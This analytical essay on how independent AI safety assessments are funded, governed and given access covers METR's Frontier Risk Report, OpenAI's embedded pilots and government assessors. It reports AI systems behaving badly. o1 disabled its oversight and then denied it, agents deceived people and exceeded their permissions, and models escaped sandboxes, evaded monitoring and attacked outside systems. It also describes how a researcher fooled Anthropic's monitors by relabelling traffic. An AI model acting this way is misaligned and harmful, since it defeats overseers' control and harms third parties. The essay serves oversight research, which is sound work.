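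Gujarat's regulator also had a record of acting on what it learned. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. More honest auditing might change a frontier developer's behaviour less if nobody can impose a comparable penalty.

Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same plant, but false reports were still common. An auditor who must leave one client still wants other clients to know it is lenient.

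### Rules for independence

Three documents set out what an independent AI assessor should look like. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, released a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues published their proposals in January 2026, and the Forum published its open letter on embedded assessments in September 2026. These are largely rules that assessors have written for themselves. Staff of METR and Apollo Research helped write the January paper. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

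Brundage and colleagues would bar the person leading an assessment from directly owning shares in the developer and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They give two reasons for not proposing a complete ban. So many experts own shares that a ban could leave too few assessors, and former employees of a private company often can't sell theirs quickly. Anthropic's stock market listing should weaken the second reason for its former staff. AEF-1 relies on disclosure of shareholdings. The Forum's letter rules out developers owning or governing an assessor but sets no explicit rule for shares that individual assessors own.

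The documents differ more on cooling-off periods, the required wait between working for a developer and assessing it, in either order. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions but don't specify a length. If a long wait would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's lead. The letter's list of minimum conditions doesn't include a waiting period. The AEF-1 checklist covers only whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor.

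Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, calls that question a glaring loophole. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR before its share sale was in talks with the company about a job. A former OpenAI employee also worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't show the earlier employment.

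METR itself disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. None of these cases shows that anyone changed a finding, but they do show that an assessor can pass the checklist with conflicts that a medical journal would expect its authors to declare. Adding a question about the last four years and about current job talks would take almost no effort.

Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the developer under assessment from controlling the assessor but doesn't bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over the company. American heart associations handle such conflicts sensibly by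 letting an expert with ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected.

An assessor that sells other services to the developer it assesses has a conflict of interest familiar from financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company, and overlooked signs of fraud. The letter's signatories would forbid assessors from having other significant business with the developer. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between assessment and consulting, and a limit on the share of an assessor's income that comes from one client. Other professions become concerned when that share reaches 10% or 15%. To stay below 15%, an AI assessor would need at least seven clients paying equal amounts, which is hard with so few frontier developers. Brundage and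 colleagues therefore suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

Brundage and colleagues and the Forum agree that an assessor's pay must not depend on the result. The letter also demands full editorial control for the assessor, and Brundage and colleagues would let a developer correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. These rules are the easiest to write into a contract, but they don't prevent a developer from choosing someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a ban on contingent pay isn't enough. The letter addresses this problem more directly by asking for funding that assessors can count on even after an unflattering report.

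### Stricter rules for stronger assurance

How independent an assessor has to be depends partly on how strong its conclusion is. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an assessor can be and which errors or deceptions it could still have missed.

| Level | Typical length | What it could still miss | Independence required | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
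| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs | Cooling-off periods, income from several clients, published terms | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion | Payment from someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
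| 4, very high | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the assessor takes most of the developer's claims on trust and might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. At level 2, it repeats some of the developer's own tests, interviews staff and checks that the model it tested is the one in use. At level 3, it can examine any system or decision and watches training runs as they happen. Level 4 is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the developer is trying to cheat, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

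The paper recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It suggested that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 with enough investment. So its strictest payment rule starts at a level nobody could yet deliver, while developers may go on paying for the kinds of assessment that exist now. Stricter rules at higher levels are understandable, since an assessor that spends years inside one company has more time to become dependent on it. But a level 1 assessor relies most on the developer's word and is the least able to notice deception, so a financial reason to trust the developer does more damage at that level.

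### Who could punish an unwelcome report

Philanthropies and AI developers currently fund assessors, and either can use that funding to punish a report it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026.

| Source of money | Who chooses the assessor | Who could punish an unwelcome report, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else |
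| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund, and the developer chooses whom to admit | Donors, by ending a grant, or the developer, by ending access |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers acting together, by paying less or changing who qualifies |
| Public levy | A public or independent body | Politicians, by changing the body's budget, powers or leadership |

Payment by the developer is simple, and funding grows with the amount of work, but this arrangement is also the closest to the old system in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from credit ratings. The study they cite compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

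Assessors funded by philanthropy don't depend on developers' fees, but their donors have interests too. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces much of the Forum members' funding to donors in the effective altruism movement, many of whom are concerned about AI catastrophe, and criticises how often staff move between these organisations and AI companies. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require donors to disclose their own stakes in AI companies. A donor with such a stake may dislike an alarming report, while one who gives out of fear of AI may lose interest after a reassuring one. An assessor with both kinds of donor is probably less vulnerable to pressure than an assessor with only one kind. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

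One proposal is a common fund to which each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In mid-2025 that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. Even the lower figure would pay for about ten level 2 assessments a year at $1 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, so no single developer could drop an assessor for a bad report about its own model. But the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, would help start the fund, and companies would have a say in the rules on who qualifies. If contributions stayed voluntary, developers could still withhold money from a fund whose assessors kept recommending that the whole industry slow down.

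A compulsory levy would take away the developer's power over an assessor's next contract. Brundage and colleagues list levies and funds run by regulators among the alternatives, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body that would both accredit and fund assessors. The developer could still lobby the politicians who set the levy, and a government that wants its national companies to win an AI race might not welcome bad news either. A levy fixed in law for several years, with a board whose members the government can't easily dismiss, would make retaliation slower and more visible.

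Insurers could also pay assessors. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Two of their co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which may benefit from the idea. Insurers also have no financial reason to estimate losses accurately beyond the most they could have to pay, and the largest AI catastrophes would cost far more than any policy covers.

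For large developers, a levy with assignment by an independent body looks like the best of these options because it comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. It would still address only part of F, since an assessor with guaranteed funding can lose access to the next model unless a law or a long contract protects that access.

### Working without an official relationship

Some organisations can publish harsh conclusions because they would lose little if developers cut ties with them. Buck writes that Redwood Research depends little on official relationships with developers, and that being blackballed would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

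An assessor that is independent of the developer gives up some access to evidence. If it uses only public evidence, it can show its whole argument for anyone to check, but it may lack the facts that would settle the question. Access to confidential records lets an assessor publish a conclusion based on them without revealing them, but readers then have to trust the assessor.

Missing facts also make it hard to score a developer fairly. If the assessor makes its best guess, a company with unusually poor safeguards scores better by not disclosing them. If the assessor assumes the worst, the company can tell its staff and others with inside knowledge that the assessor has no idea what is going on. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on safety. It initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, which made the scores less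 credible to some people at Google DeepMind.

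## What outside assessors are allowed to see

Assessors with an official relationship to a developer can also lack the facts they need to settle a question, because the developer decides how much to show them. Some get only the access any customer has, while others can question the engineers who trained the model. Deeper access lets an assessor check more of the developer's safety claims, but it exposes more information that a thief or rival would want.

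### Seven kinds of access

Anyone can send a model requests through its public interface. An assessor needs this access to check whether the safeguards stop an ordinary customer from getting dangerous help. Giving assessors this access adds almost no security risk, although publishing a list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers.

Testing through the public interface can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the assessor can't tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards stopped it. Some developers therefore give assessors a version without the safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of such versions by METR and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. However, anyone who steals an assessor's login can then use the unprotected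 model.

An assessor needs a model's chain of thought to judge whether the model made an honest mistake or pursued a hidden aim. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 without seeing its chain of thought. In one test, o1 disabled its oversight and then denied it in a follow-up interview. Apollo asked the model to summarise its reasoning, but OpenAI warned in the system card that the summaries might not be faithful. The security risk of sharing the raw text is mostly commercial, since a competitor could train its own model on it.

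Earlier checkpoints help an assessor check that training didn't produce a harmful tendency and then hide it. A model may scheme, appearing to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Charnock and colleagues explain that signs of scheming can increase during training and later vanish because the model stops writing the reasoning down or learns to phrase it innocently. They cite a training run of OpenAI's o3 in which explicit mentions of being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

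A developer can share a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, through the same kind of interface as a finished model, so this takes little extra work. Sharing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is much riskier. With the weights, an assessor can study the model's internal computations or retrain it to draw out hidden abilities, but a thief who copied them would have the whole model and could remove its protections.

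A developer may also claim that it never rewarded a model for cheating. To check this, an assessor has to see the training tasks and how the developer graded them. For example, a coding task might give full marks to a model that rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. Training tasks are valuable trade secrets, but Charnock and colleagues suggest showing assessors a random sample, because this material is sensitive mainly in bulk. Logs of internal use can support the claim that no model has tried to escape oversight during that use, but they may also contain employees' private information and details of unreleased products.

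Internal documents can show how much a reported number means. If a developer reports that its monitors catch 95% of simulated sabotage, an assessor who reads the original test report might find that the simulated attacks were weak or that the test skipped part of the system. But sharing documents carries a legal risk, because a court may order their disclosure. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

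An assessor has to talk to staff to find out whether they follow the written procedures. A rule may require someone to review every alert within an hour, but the people on duty know whether that happens at weekends. They may also mention trade secrets or complaints they haven't taken to management. The developer can't easily control what an assessor learns this way, and some employees may say less in front of an outsider.

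### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR combined several of these kinds of access for its Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire from METR about the models' abilities and how staff used and monitored them.

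METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity separately.

METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

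To assess agents' motives, METR relied mainly on incidents from system cards, incidents that companies reported privately, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

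The evidence on opportunity included the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. One monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The researcher could change one setting to relabel an agent's traffic and avoid monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

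But the researcher could plan in private, which a model that reasons in a monitored chain of thought can't do. METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that models of that time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so this conclusion is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

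METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information about it that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies that right. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

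The agreements still gave the companies a lot of protection. Each could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

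METR disclosed that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main conclusion, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions, but says that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and some of its judgement calls. Readers therefore learn that monitoring varied in quality but can't easily tell which company's was worst, so that company is under less pressure to improve.

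### Why testing a finished model comes too late

Outside assessors have mostly tested models shortly before release. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them. It said less about outsiders examining the company itself.

Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three problems with this approach. Some of the worst harm could happen during internal deployment, long before release, for example if a model sabotaged the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures and controls, which a tester can't find by examining the model. And evaluation awareness can distort the results of a final test.

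In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, the company's models exploited a flaw in their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. They evaded OpenAI's monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A test of the final checkpoint would have come too late to prevent this, which supports the argument for earlier testing.

METR and Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits so they could ask more questions and address gaps in their draft. They received transcripts of the agents' work and could ask how OpenAI had compiled them, but they couldn't send requests to the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

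On-site access therefore doesn't give an assessor all the evidence. The investigators could identify a likely motive for the attack, which was to learn how the program scoring the models worked. Without access to the model, they couldn't rerun the situation with the scorer removed to see whether the attack stopped. A developer can truthfully say it gave outsiders access even if they couldn't run the most important test.

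In September 2026 several company heads backed embedded assessment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to it and promised an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" for independent assessors. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, short of a commitment.

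These pledges were part of a wider call by company leaders to slow frontier development, with embedded assessors as the first step. Apollo welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that the assessments "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues published their paper the same month through GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They say a developer and an assessor need to settle seven questions before the work starts.

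| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, security limits on those agents, the models' alignment | All three as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, continuously | Continuously |
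| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Scheduled reviews only until a continuous presence is feasible, and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What are the terms? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, the details | A detailed report at least every three months |
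| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

Under the recommendation on access, a developer should give assessors whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason. Without such a rule, assessors have to justify each request for access to a system they may not yet understand.

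Charnock and colleagues prefer assessors to be present continuously because developers keep changing their models, tools and monitors. A review done in March may be largely out of date by June. A developer that can choose the date may also invite assessors when it expects a good result. Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and examiners work permanently inside American banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

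An inspector who shares an office with the developer's staff for years may begin to see things their way. Charnock et al. suggest that the inspector's colleagues outside the developer periodically review the findings. That would help, but these reviewers would have to rely on evidence that the embedded team collected.

Working on site can also make deep access safer. To test sensitive systems remotely, an assessor needs login details that work over the internet, which hackers could steal. On site, the developer can provide a locked room and a company laptop, log what the assessor does and check any material before it leaves. When the European Central Bank's inspectors visit a bank, they work in a locked room with read-only access to the relevant systems.

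Assessors may still remember valuable information after they leave. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor with a similar restriction on joining competitors could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who can leave for a rival at any time.

They mostly think a developer has to accept the risk of bad publicity, since the point of an assessment is to find problems. But they mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. A developer could use such a clause to cancel an assessment because it had gone badly, so any clause should at least require the assessor to announce the withdrawal.

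Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Their conclusion is plausible given what METR found at Anthropic, but the evidence comes from two short exercises. They also acknowledge that nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment focused on agents' security controls and permissions, which are among the most sensitive systems to show an outsider.

### OpenAI's four pilots

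In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. These could include source code, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

| Assessor | Main question | Access | Important limit |
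|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, researchers | OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its own checks missed? | Samples of checkpoints and of the model's work in training and tests, monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
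| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | No published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix problems? | Models' internal computations | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

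Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its results, and reward hacking is when the model gets those rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the selected run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors, after completing an earlier one.

Apollo planned to send six people for four months to examine four claims: training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer's control, strong tests don't draw out such behaviour, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo had proposed these claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, published in October 2026. The assessor therefore helped choose the question and set a demanding one, which is a strength of the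 pilot. Apollo planned two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining three claims.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is shorter. Transluce staff were to start in early December and stay for six weeks, with access to at least one internal-only model. They can also run some of their own tests. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

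#### Pay and the choice of staff

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing and provides devices and desks. It is less clear who pays for the other three pilots. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like a contract job for OpenAI, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. That makes it useful, but weak as an independent check. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

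OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but OpenAI could also use "confidentiality" to reject a researcher it considers too willing to talk to the press. Transluce could make misuse easier to spot by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and on which grounds.

#### Conversations and attestation

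Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them in an attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for nine days in October. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. Without those logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, because engineers can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But the rule also gives the company control over facts that exist only in its employees' memories. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing, though they may not learn whether it was a nine-day gap or an unimportant detail.

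#### Redaction and internal-only models

Apollo may have to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to discuss such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

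Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can see its report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category is broad, because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The rule on internal-only models is more serious. If Transluce finds that a released model behaves well and an internal one deceives its supervisors, it can publish only the first result. Embedded assessment is supposed to reveal this kind of internal risk. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public, customers and OpenAI's competitors won't learn of the internal problem from Transluce's published report.

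#### Requests and disputes

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Charnock and colleagues would require a specific reason for each refusal. Transluce will instead publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

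If the two organisations disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and if necessary raise concerns with the committee directly. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. The right to go directly to directors matters because the executives who refused access might otherwise control how the directors hear about it. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governing structure, and a six-week pilot could end before the committee settles a dispute.

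### The promise of employee-like access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence against any claim that the pilots fulfil Altman's September pledge, because Transluce accepted the terms and has reason to maintain a good relationship with the company.

Many safety researchers made the same complaint when the pilots began, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and called the four assessors good choices, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI had presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord commitments, without mentioning the pledge. Mowshowitz thought this looked like a retreat from the pledge, which was stronger, but hoped the pilots would turn out to be a step towards it.

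Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded assessment.

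Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. The company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety.

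Chen and Meinke may partly be talking about different things. In its announcement, OpenAI split Apollo's work into two stages and promised only "selected" models and checkpoints for the first. If Chen's "initial access" means the first stage, OpenAI could still provide much more later. But Meinke described a limit on the full scope, and Chen didn't say in the reply what the second stage would include. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing that scope.

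If the narrow scope applies to the whole pilot, Apollo can't do the work that OpenAI announced. Records from one part of one training run might help it judge whether that part encouraged subversion, but not whether models had attempted subversion while working inside the company, because those attempts would appear in logs of internal use. In a memo, researchers at Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, similarly judged the access insufficient for assessing Apollo's four claims. They said it fell short of OpenAI's announcement, which itself fell short of Altman's promise.

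Faisal notes that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has offered outside assessors as an alternative. That argument is much weaker if the company can narrow an assessment after announcing it. On the other hand, Apollo's right to discuss its limits seems to have worked as intended, because outsiders learned of the problem while OpenAI still had time to correct it, rather than from a footnote months later.

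### Terms at other developers

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, looks stronger than OpenAI's pilots in at least one respect, because it follows a pledge of ongoing access, while OpenAI's pilots give Apollo four months and Transluce six weeks. Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal AI tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but, like OpenAI, it can ask for redactions.

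Google and Meta both shared internal models and confidential answers with outside assessors for the Frontier Risk Report, but that project didn't place assessors inside either company. The only two embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe took place at Anthropic and OpenAI. Musk's support for embedded assessment doesn't commit xAI to any particular terms on who may enter, which models they may test or what they may publish.

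## Assessments run by governments

Apollo can complain publicly about the scope of its pilot at OpenAI, but it has no legal right to see more. A government can give an assessor that right, but of the three main government assessors, only the European Union's AI Office has it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the models that developers agree to show them.

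Britain set up AISI in 2023 inside its technology ministry and gave it no legal powers of its own. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and also relies on voluntary agreements. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, points out that developers have no obligation to listen to either body. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gets its powers from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

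| | UK AISI (April 2026) | US CAISI (September 2026) | EU AI Office (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, without powers of its own | Part of the Commerce Department, working by agreement | The AI Act |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Only by risking a fine or staying out of the EU market |
| When does it see a model? | Often before release, if the developer agrees | Often before release, if the developer agrees | No routine test before release, but it can demand access |
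| What can it demand? | Nothing | Nothing | Documents, information and access to the model |
| Who publishes the findings? | AISI, the developer or both | CAISI, the developer or both | The Commission, within EU secrecy rules |
| Can it delay or restrict a model? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it in the EU |

### AISI's test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI let AISI test GPT-5.5 before releasing it in April 2026. AISI examined how well the model could carry out cyberattacks and whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop the public from using it to do so.

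AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer judged it about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly worse. Outside government, SecureBio said GPT-5.5 could help solve virology laboratory problems at an above-expert level.

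Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public, but OpenAI wanted to release a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone. The model would answer dangerous cyber requests only from people OpenAI had vetted, so the safety of the release depended heavily on its safeguards. AISI's specialists needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards across many kinds of request.

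OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not properly test that version, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

AISI's finding influenced the safeguards, but AISI had no say in whether the repair was good enough. OpenAI's evidence that the repair worked is also weaker than a second attempt by AISI would have been. Blocking jailbreaks that testers have already verified shows only that the filters work against known attacks. AISI's team might have found a new one in another six hours. Several days of failed attempts by the team would have been much better evidence for releasing the model.

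OpenAI had other defences, including monitoring users' requests and banning accounts that raised too many warnings. Transformer acknowledges this and says the model may well have been safe, but objects that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. It concludes that no frontier developer should make the final decision about its own model. A less drastic change would be for developers to finalise their safeguards a week or two before launch and give AISI that version. That would have answered the open question about GPT-5.5 without giving the government a veto.

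### What the EU can compel

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents and information, and can fine a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code. If the evaluation raises serious concerns about a risk across the EU, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market.

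Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is about eleven days' revenue. Some developers might rather pay that than hold back their best model for months. Losing access to the European market would be much worse for them, but it would also hurt European businesses that use the model, so the Commission may hesitate to impose that.

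Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so even if these powers had existed in April, the AI Office might have started evaluating GPT-5.5 only after its public release.

The Commission can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom it appointed in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia, according to the Commission. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, the experts should make their declarations of interest public. The AI Act allows the panel to formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. This gives people outside the Commission a way to prompt an evaluation, but the AI Office decides whether to carry one out.

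### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

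Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about these incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The AI Office's ability to demand what the companies had left out is the clearest practical advantage of compulsory powers so far.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has described the requests in general terms. They cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

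On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping control. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts warned that many incidents may go unreported and that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices.

#### Whether research is exempt

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore clearly doesn't apply to these incidents. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

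A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That company operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

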